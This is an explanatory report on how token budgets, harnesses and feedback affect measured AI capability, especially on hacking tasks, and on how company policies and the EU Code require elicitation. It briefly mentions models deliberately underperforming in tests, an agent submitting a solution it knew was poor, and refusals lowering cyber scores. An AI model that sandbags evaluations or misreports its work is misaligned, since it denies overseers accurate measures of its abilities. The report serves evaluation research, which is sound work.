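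Evaluators can make selective correction harder by writing the correction rules before they know how each change affects the score, and applying them to random samples of passes and failures. They can also publish the original score beside the corrected one, with a reason for every run they changed. Dubois and colleagues add that examples should illustrate a finding without replacing figures for the whole set of transcripts.

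Outsiders can check these decisions only if they can read the logs. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, and the maintainers of SWE-bench have begun to release logs with their rankings. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs for the tests they report with new models. They accept that companies will object over privacy, trade secrets and the risk of answers leaking into training data, and they propose removing sensitive material or giving independent evaluators restricted access.

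## Late 2025 to 2026: token budgets become a main cause of low scores

Reviewers find no mistake in some failed runs because the agent was still working when it reached its token limit. Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to worry about token limits. The performance of METR's GPT-4 agents had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. A year later, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that every model did better with more tokens, but that most levelled off far below the limit. Models of that period lost track of their work, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long jobs, so with a larger budget they mostly kept failing.

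AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that this changed with models released from November 2025 onward.

### Runs of 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Runs this long don't fit in a model's context window, so AISI's harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a run to make room for more.

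Larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets evaluators typically allowed.

The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds a little over five points. Gaining the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

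An average run at AISI's limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, with a few challenges approaching $100. At $10 a run, an evaluator could give a model five attempts at each of 71 tasks for about $3,550. That is far below METR's 2024 upper limit of $2 million for a whole evaluation, though a large set of hard tasks would cost much more than $3,550.

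AISI could not separate the models' contribution from the harness's. Older and newer models ran in the same type of harness, which suggests that the newer models themselves were better at using long runs. But compaction was also necessary, so a tester who only raised the token limit in an older harness might have seen no gain. The samples showed the effect but were too small to determine any model's true success rate.

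### Cost per success

A 1% success rate may not stop an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If each run costs $1 and 1% succeed, a success costs $100 on average.

On one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so the average cost per success was $224. An attacker who spent that much would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance. A success rate this low is usually estimated from very few successes, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

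The cost per success depends on the limit at which the evaluator stops each run. Suppose the evaluator runs a model on one task 100 times and, for simplicity, every run uses the full limit.

| Spending limit per run | Successes in 100 runs | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $4 | 10 | $400 | $40 |
| $10 | 20 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $20 | 22 | $2,000 | $91 |

Stopping each run at $4 and starting again gives the lowest cost per success. A $1 limit ends almost every run too early, while with a $20 limit, most of the extra money goes on runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success followed a similar U-shaped curve on their difficult challenges, and AISI suggests using the curve's lowest point to choose a budget.

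The low point is a good guide to what an attack would cost someone who can restart freely, but stopping there can understate the highest success rate the model can reach. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at $4 would report 10%, although a longer run succeeds 22% of the time. The higher figure matters more for an attacker who has only one chance at a well-defended target. Irregular acknowledges that its measure suits attackers who try many targets and lose little by failing, and that falling prices can quickly make a dollar figure outdated.

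Cost per success is undefined for a task that no run solved, so Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up. A failure after $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a failure after $2.

### Seven benchmarks, with and without feedback

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a paper led by AISI researchers, tested whether the effect extended beyond hacking. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They added existing results from two AISI hacking tests: a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In total, the paper covers twelve models, most of them tested on only some of the benchmarks.

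The researchers changed the usual set-up by raising the token budget, using compaction, and letting the model submit up to 999 answers in each run. After each answer, the harness prompted the model to refine it or try something different. A run ended early if the model gave three nearly identical answers in a row.

The study tested two kinds of feedback on the five main benchmarks. With the first, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer. With the second, called oracle feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score. A fully correct answer ended the run. The model attempted each task five times under each condition.

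The table gives the average gain, in points, from raising the budget beyond what published tests typically allow. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Average gain | Where the curves flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Early for the two oldest models; most newer ones were still rising |
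| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Above the typical budget for most models; a few were still rising |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models were still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Within the typical budget for all six models |
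| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | – | 50 million | – | All ten models were still rising |
| The Last Ones | – | 100 million | – | Three of five models were still rising |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the typical budget was already close to the tested one. Scores rose 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, or about nine points per tenfold increase, which is not far below FrontierMath's 11.7. The rate on SWE-Bench Pro is about one point, so SWE-Bench Pro is the software benchmark where extra tokens had nearly stopped helping.

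AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both descriptions can be right. Most of the improvement came below 10 million tokens, which is within the range already allowed by the published tests with the largest token budgets.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems, and some of them may have been in the newer models' training data.

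Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more consistently. Token use per solved task fell less consistently, on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Evaluators can also divide a large token budget among several short runs instead of using it all on one long run. At the highest budgets, dividing the tokens among ten runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

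*When Agents Slow Down*, published in September 2026, followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems kept improving, but more and more slowly, and beyond a certain point starting a new run added more than continuing an old one. The paper compares solutions by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a side with ten times as many attempts has the best one ten times out of eleven. Long runs gained faster than that at first and more slowly later.

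### Is it fair to tell a model that its answer is correct?

In hacking, an attacker, or a model working for one, can usually see when a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues think oracle feedback is most realistic where something outside the model, such as code execution or a formal proof, can check the answer. Both hacking tests in their study used oracle feedback without hints about partial progress.

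Oracle feedback is much less realistic for questions whose answers nobody can look up. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing resubmissions added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone who asks a model an expert question normally has no answer key, so their gain would be closer to 9.3 points. Similarly, someone following a model's laboratory advice might work for days before discovering that it was wrong.

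SWE-Bench Pro falls in between, because programmers can run a project's existing tests but not the benchmark's hidden grading tests. Resubmission added 16.0 points with oracle feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, oracle feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

Even the scores without feedback include some help, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct, although nobody had told the model which one to keep. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having another language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

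Giving an agent feedback from tools is easier to defend, because a real user's agent would get it too. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of spending a small token budget on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 5,000 tokens, an agent that saw the results of each attempt solved 93% of the tasks, while separate attempts without feedback solved 78%. With 1,000 tokens, the separate attempts did better, 80% to 58%. The test was small and the model dates from 2025, but the results fit AISI's view that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its work.

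### Two hours or fourteen

The token budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported an estimate that the time horizon on its hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had limited every run to 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this understated what the newest models could do. The limit kept models comparable over time, and without it they solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

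AISI later used a different statistical fit to produce estimates for larger budgets. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. If the 60% refers to the rate of doubling, a four-month doubling time at the small budget would become two and a half months at the large one.

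A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a tester who kept to 2.5 million tokens would have to wait about 13 months to measure the horizon already measured with 50 million tokens.

AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A model that improves mainly on long tasks will therefore show little of that improvement in a test with a small token budget.

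AISI estimates that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time it takes a human, or somewhat more slowly. It also says that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, which is inconsistent with that estimate. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so it should need at most about 40 times as many tokens, which would be tens or hundreds of millions. The underlying analysis was still unpublished, and AISI notes that tasks of the same length vary a lot.

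The 14-hour figure is also uncertain because it exceeds the longest task AISI tested, which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and few of those have been timed with human experts. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even with 2.5 million tokens, so a small budget doesn't always stop a model from finishing long tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, the fitted horizon depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical method.

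The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the budget, because AISI estimated the horizons from success rates cut off at each token limit. An agent told it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster and submitted sooner. METR (2026), in a July review of ways to measure ability, recommends telling agents their budget for this reason, though it doesn't know how large the effect is. The evidence that larger budgets lengthen the horizon is strong, but the factor of seven is a rough estimate.

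### METR's comparison of harnesses

METR got a different result for token budgets on software tasks. Its February 2026 comparison of harnesses, which found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex, also found that raising Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so it belongs to the generation in which AISI saw the shift.

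METR used its own harnesses, a ReAct loop for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and still others rate those actions. Claude Code and Codex have far longer prompts that include instructions to keep a to-do list, and Claude Code can also start helper agents.

The transcripts suggest why the extra features of Codex and Claude Code didn't help. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering to do more work for a nonexistent user, and a larger token budget can't help an agent that stops early. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. In another task, it spent most of its limited queries on a script that didn't print the results. METR thought that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early,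 might produce moderately better results. It also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might do better there than GPT-5.

The difference in token budgets may explain why METR's result differs from AISI's. METR's smaller budget, 8 million tokens, was already more than three times AISI's 2.5 million, so METR tested only the upper part of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on SWE-Bench Pro in a similar range, between 16 million and 30 million tokens. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the gains it saw in hacking may not hold for all software tasks.

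### Where the curves stay flat

Scores plateaued most clearly on HealthBench, where none of the six models improved much beyond 16,000 tokens, even with a limit of 10 million. One possible explanation is that the models answer medical questions from what they know, with no tools to look anything up or test whether an answer is right. McFadyen and colleagues also mention other explanations, including a harness that doesn't suit the task and an automated grader that misses further improvement.

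This plateau depends on how the tester spends the tokens. When the researchers divided the budget among ten runs, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%, so the models could write better answers than they usually did. But only the grader, using criteria written by physicians, could identify the good answers, so a patient could not have benefited from the increase.

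Hacking and defending against hackers may also respond differently to larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that spending more raised success on Cybench, a hacking test, although unevenly across tasks. On BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some of its rivals. The paper suggests that finding the right records matters more there than working for longer.

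Some apparent gains from larger budgets are also false. In July 2026, METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Every agent's best recorded time improved as it spent more. When METR measured the final versions again, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that runs enough experiments will eventually record a fast one.

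GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR compared them with people by estimating an expenditure horizon, the budget at which humans and an agent would make the same progress. Agents are better value only below that budget. METR estimated from interviews with two contributors that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. After more than $10,000 of spending on agents, it put the horizons between zero and $3,000, so at budgets above $3,000 even the best agents would be less useful than a person with the same money.

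### Is the elicitation gap shrinking?

Under-elicitation may be shrinking because developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, use tools and work through long tasks, which does much of what outsiders once had to do with prompts and harnesses. METR's comparison fits this account, since expensive commercial harnesses did not measurably outperform a simple loop. Some of AISI's results fit it too. Newer models gained less from repeated answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, and less from parallel attempts on all five main benchmarks, partly because they solved more tasks the first time.

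AISI expects the gap between measured and actual ability to widen unless evaluators change their methods, because newer models make better use of large budgets. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by METR staff, joelbkr gives examples from AI research tasks. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to score higher. On WeirdML, agents spend at most a few dollars on machine learning tasks that would take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

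The post also says that METR's researchers were surprised that RE-Bench scores never leveled off as they allowed more attempts. Scores within a single attempt did tend to level off. The continued gains depended on choosing the best of many attempts, which is easy on RE-Bench because the agent can see its score as it works.

Training may also leave some abilities under-elicited. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and developers have a strong commercial reason to concentrate on coding. Messier work, such as running a small business or using a graphical interface for days, gets less reinforcement learning and less attention from developers. Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points between harnesses on a test of general assistance, and METR's result for software may not apply to that kind of work.

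Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* questions whether all of the budget effect should count as extra performance from more computation. Larger tasks take people longer too, so a model whose cost stays at the same fraction of a human's as tasks get longer is simply doing more work. On this view, testers should separately track gains that come from spending close to what a human would cost, or more, because they can make the jump to that level of spending only once.

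AISI's runs were far from that point. METR's NanoGPT study valued skilled labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, AISI's most expensive run, at under $60, cost less than half an hour of an expert's time. By that standard, 50 million tokens is a reasonable amount of effort, and a test that stops at 2 million under-elicits the model.

The two sides are mostly describing different things, harness design and token budgets. On software tasks, developers' training has probably reduced how much outsiders can raise scores with a better harness. Small token budgets now lower scores more than they used to on tasks where an agent can check its own progress. Hacking is one of those tasks, so a dangerous capability evaluation that keeps the token limits of 2024 is likely to miss more capability with each new generation of models.

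### Reporting a curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, readers can see that the final score is only a lower bound. In a 2026 ICML talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown made the same proposal for safety tests as well as ordinary benchmarks.

METR thinks a single score is enough when performance hardly changes with spending. Testers can report the score at the plateau if performance levels off, but they need a measure that includes the slope if it keeps rising. A curve of performance against spending also makes results from different developers easier to compare, since a score for one attempt on a small budget isn't comparable to the best of many long attempts. *CT0* (2026), an October paper on a cybersecurity model, says that a Cybench score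 without a budget "measures the budget as much as the model" and fixes its own budget in advance.

It is hard to know how far to extend the curve. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", large enough that a model has stopped solving new tasks, and to find ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones.

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues made some progress on prediction by studying tasks individually. For any one task, the number of tokens a model needs falls within a fairly narrow range, so the model's success rate rises steeply at a certain budget. The curve for a whole benchmark is smooth because it combines many tasks whose success rates rise at different budgets.

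They used this pattern to distinguish successive generations of models with 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation gave each model five runs at each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run and nearly 27 billion in total. But they found it hard to predict which additional tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to show that one model is better than another, but a developer still needs the long runs to find out whether its model can carry out a particular attack.

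## 2023 to 2026: elicitation enters company policies, government protocols and law

Publishing a curve of scores against token budgets is voluntary, as is following most of what researchers have proposed about harnesses, transcripts and fine-tuning. Some rules on elicitation have more force, because a company has publicly promised to follow them or because a regulator can ask whether a company followed them.

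### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It was a set of public commitments about catastrophic risks, such as a model directly causing thousands of deaths. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A test that underestimated a model's capabilities could therefore have delayed the promised protections.

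According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the early testing rules called for Anthropic to use 1% of compute for elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous level of capability, and test again after three months of improvements made since training.

The 1% rule was easy to check, since a company's own records show how much computation it used. If the figure refers to training computation, most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 would have needed less than 1%. But the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how good the elicitation was. The harness built for GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench, for example, depended on good design and took little computation to run. A team's harness could therefore be good or bad whether or not the team met the 1% rule.

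The buffer left room for improvement between tests, though perhaps not enough. Anthropic measures progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both counts as a ninefold increase. If a model is just outside a sixfold buffer and the developer tests again after a fourfold increase in effective compute, the new model is only a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold. That margin has to cover any capabilities the testers failed to elicit. Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey were worth more than a factor of five on the tasks that suited them.

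Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, dropped the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic instead committed to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research might change a model's performance on the same tasks. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three to six months of accumulated improvements, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

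A rule that testers must match what an adversary would try suits a safety test better than a spending rule does, but compliance is harder to check. Anthropic decides who the adversary is and what they would try, so an auditor can only judge whether those assumptions are reasonable.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a preliminary test established whether a model was notably more capable than the last one Anthropic had tested in full. A model qualified if automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those methods. A harness invented one month after a full assessment might therefore go untested for another five months, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the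 policy, ordered an assessment earlier.

In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, as METR had recommended when an evaluator can't repair a faulty test. But the wording excluded surprising advances and private ones, such as a harness that a state's hackers keep secret.

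The policy also had no threshold for hacking, the field with the most evidence of under-elicitation, so a test that found a serious hacking ability would not have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and promised tests before or after deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced these assessment rules on 24 February 2026. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its models' capabilities, its protections and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but sets no minimum standard of elicitation and no rule about testing helpful-only models. In version 3.4, from July 2026, elicitation appears only in the changelog's account of the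 rules dropped in 2024.

Anthropic argues that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so developers should have to make a strong overall argument for safety. The quality of that argument depends on who reviews it. An outside review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits information that matters to the conclusion. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one.

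The reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to comment on its reasoning, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model. Without access, they could point out that a harness looks weak but couldn't try a better one. A third party also reviews each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but this review doesn't cover substantive outcomes.

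The missing clause doesn't prove that Anthropic's testers now do less. Anthropic writes that separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy, so a stricter standard may exist elsewhere. But the 2026 policy itself gives readers neither the number they could check in 2023 nor the standard they could argue about in 2024.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The fullest public account of the attacker OpenAI had in mind comes from its tests of gpt-oss, in which the company assumed a skilled attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computation.

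Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes a similar attacker in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The policy uses this team to define a dangerous capability, but does not instruct testers to match the performance the team could elicit from a model.

The companies' reports also differ on helpful-only models. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2025 comparison by the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists them among the methods Anthropic reports for its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reports using them where relevant but doesn't specify in which tests. The comparison lists no such models for Google DeepMind.

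### The AI Security Institute's protocol

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute wrote an elicitation protocol for its own researchers. Its Science of Evaluations team had found that methods were inconsistent and rarely carried over from one model or task to another, which made it hard to build on earlier results. The team spent two months standardising how the institute runs elicitation experiments and published a checklist.

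The checklist starts with experimental design, in which researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. Without a baseline, as in XBOW's announcement about GPT-5, nobody can tell what an elicitation method has added. Researchers also have to prevent data leakage and account for differences between development and test tasks. Palisade's 95% on InterCode-CTF would not have met that standard because it was a score on Palisade's own development tasks.

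The researchers then work on the prompt and harness. They look for and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. Taken literally, that last instruction has no end point, whereas METR's guidelines have a stopping rule for a similar stage.

Researchers at the AI Security Institute also report methods that didn't work, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. Reporting these failures also helps readers judge whether an apparent success was due to chance. If a team tests ten useless prompts independently at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to help. A reader who sees only that prompt will think the team has found an elicitation gap.

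The protocol binds nobody outside the institute, and it treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms for a working group to develop. Despite its efforts to elicit models' full capabilities, the institute found later in 2025 that refusals had lowered models' scores on its cybersecurity tests.

### The European Union's code

The European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) has much more detailed requirements. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The chapter defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities or tendencies so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range someone could probably reach.

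Companies that sign the chapter must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, such as deliberately doing badly in a test. The chapter's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the model's harness, its tools and the amount of computation it may use.

The chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. So a company can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way.

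The European Commission adds two minimum standards. The first requires signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in each risk scenario. Signatories write those scenarios themselves, and the chapter gives no figures for these people's skill or budget. It does give figures for one type of attacker that signatories must protect a model's weights against. That attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. For elicitation, a company could assume that the people misusing its model are much less capable than this, although it would still have to use state-of-the-art techniques.

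The second is to match the way people will use the model, including any harness or tools. This covers products that already run on similar models, if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer that knew of XBOW's agent, which already ran on other companies' models, would therefore struggle to defend a hacking test with a much weaker harness.

Neither minimum fits every risk. If the risk is that humans lose control of a model, there may be no misuser to match. Protection against under-elicitation then depends mostly on the state-of-the-art requirement and the rule against deception.

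The chapter also sets out what evaluators need in order to meet these standards:

- **Access.** They should have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. METR had six days with o1-preview.
- **Computation.** The budget should allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- **Engineering.** The team needs support to look through results for bugs and refusals that lower the scores, and to fix them.

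Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or they search early and can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would let a second team try to beat the developer's score, as METR had suggested.

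### How the Commission can check

The Code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls.

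A signatory that under-elicits a model loses its simplest argument that it complies with the Act, although the Code itself is not a statute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may influence expectations in the rest of the world.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* sets out the reporting rules. By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory to the Code generally has to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing how it elicited the model in each relevant evaluation, what resources its testers had, and how the scores compare with human results where those exist. The signatory must also justify its safety margin, which has to account for possible under-elicitation. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

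The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to reliably find a moderately common fault. If a bug spoiled one run in ten, five random runs would have a 41% chance of including a spoiled one, compared with 96% for thirty runs. The AI Office may ask for more samples, so the five are most useful for deciding whether to look further.

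Signatories have to update the report when its justification no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, more computation per run or a material improvement in evaluation methods. A result like Project Naptime's could therefore require a signatory to revisit a finding about a model that hasn't changed. Signatories also have to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged. Because of this exemption, a signatory with an unchanged model has to notice for itself when methods improve.

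The table compares these rules with Anthropic's.

| Text | When to test or report again | How hard to try | Allowance for what a test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After three months of improvements | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of improvements | Match potential adversaries | Informal estimate of later gains |
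| EU Code, 2025 | Every six months for the most capable models, and after material changes | State of the art, and match misusers and expected use | Safety margin of no set size |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months | "Significant effort" | No set buffer |

The Code's full elicitation standard applies before a model goes on the market. During development, signatories may use lighter evaluations that need not meet the standard, and the results help them decide whether to look more closely. A weak early test could miss a dangerous ability in a model that the company is already using internally.

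Enforcement also depends on people who can recognise a bad harness. In a statement published with the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that its existing staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines. The experts had written the rules for about five to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, and the experts cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years.

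The public will see much less than the AI Office does. Companies need to publish only a summarised Model Report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must include a high-level description of the results, but it can leave out how the company elicited them.

### Registering a test in advance

A different proposal would make it easier to check whether a test went as planned. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for planning and reporting any AI evaluation. Two of the ten researchers work at the AI Office. Under the protocol, a team running an evaluation defines its goals, designs the evaluation and plans the work, then registers the plan before collecting results. The team may change the plan later but must document and justify the changes.

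The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where most countries require the methods of a clinical trial to be recorded and approved before it begins. Carro and colleagues say that recent system cards give little information about why the developer chose its tests or whether it ran others that it didn't report. They worry that developers will select flattering results. In a dangerous capability evaluation, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a flattering result is a low score, which a developer can get by making little effort, without hiding anything.

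An evaluator could register in advance the token budget, the number of attempts, the held-out tasks, the point at which tuning stops and the rules for correcting failures. If it planned 30 attempts per task and reported one, readers would know to ask why. It couldn't register every prompt in advance, because good elicitation involves finding out what goes wrong and trying again.

The protocol is only a proposal, meant mainly for small and medium-sized teams without established procedures. Carro and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan is meant to build a robust evaluation ecosystem, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has released a series of evaluation programmes and reports. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main team for testing AI models.

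### What prompted the rules

Anthropic had its 1% rule and sixfold buffer in September 2023, after ARC Evals' preliminary tests of GPT-4 but six months before METR's guidelines and nine months before Project Naptime. This order rules out the simplest explanation for such rules, that companies wrote them after testers missed capabilities in some well-known cases.

Anthropic acknowledges METR's influence only in general terms, writing in version 2.2 that it designed its policy in the spirit of METR's framework for responsible scaling policies. The acknowledgement doesn't mention METR's elicitation guidelines. METR published its post about the framework on 26 September 2023, a week after the first version of Anthropic's policy took effect, so the post can't have prompted that version, though the two organisations may well have discussed the idea beforehand.

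Anthropic's revision of October 2024 made its testing rules less specific. Anthropic said that frequent testing was a burden and that specific methods could become outdated. New elicitation research may be part of the second reason, but Anthropic names no example. Project Naptime, which came four months before the revision, does not seem to have driven it, since that would probably have led to stricter rules about harnesses or a threshold for hacking. Hacking still had no threshold in the version of May 2025.

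Naptime also had little immediate effect on its target, since Meta's next exploitation scores again came from single prompts.

OpenAI's announcement of SWE-bench Verified provides the clearest link between an episode and a change in a developer's approach. In it, OpenAI cited the spread in GPT-4's scores as a reason to repeat tests after training. That episode concerned software repair, not hacking. The AI Security Institute also justifies its protocol with research on the gains from elicitation, but it doesn't name Naptime or METR.

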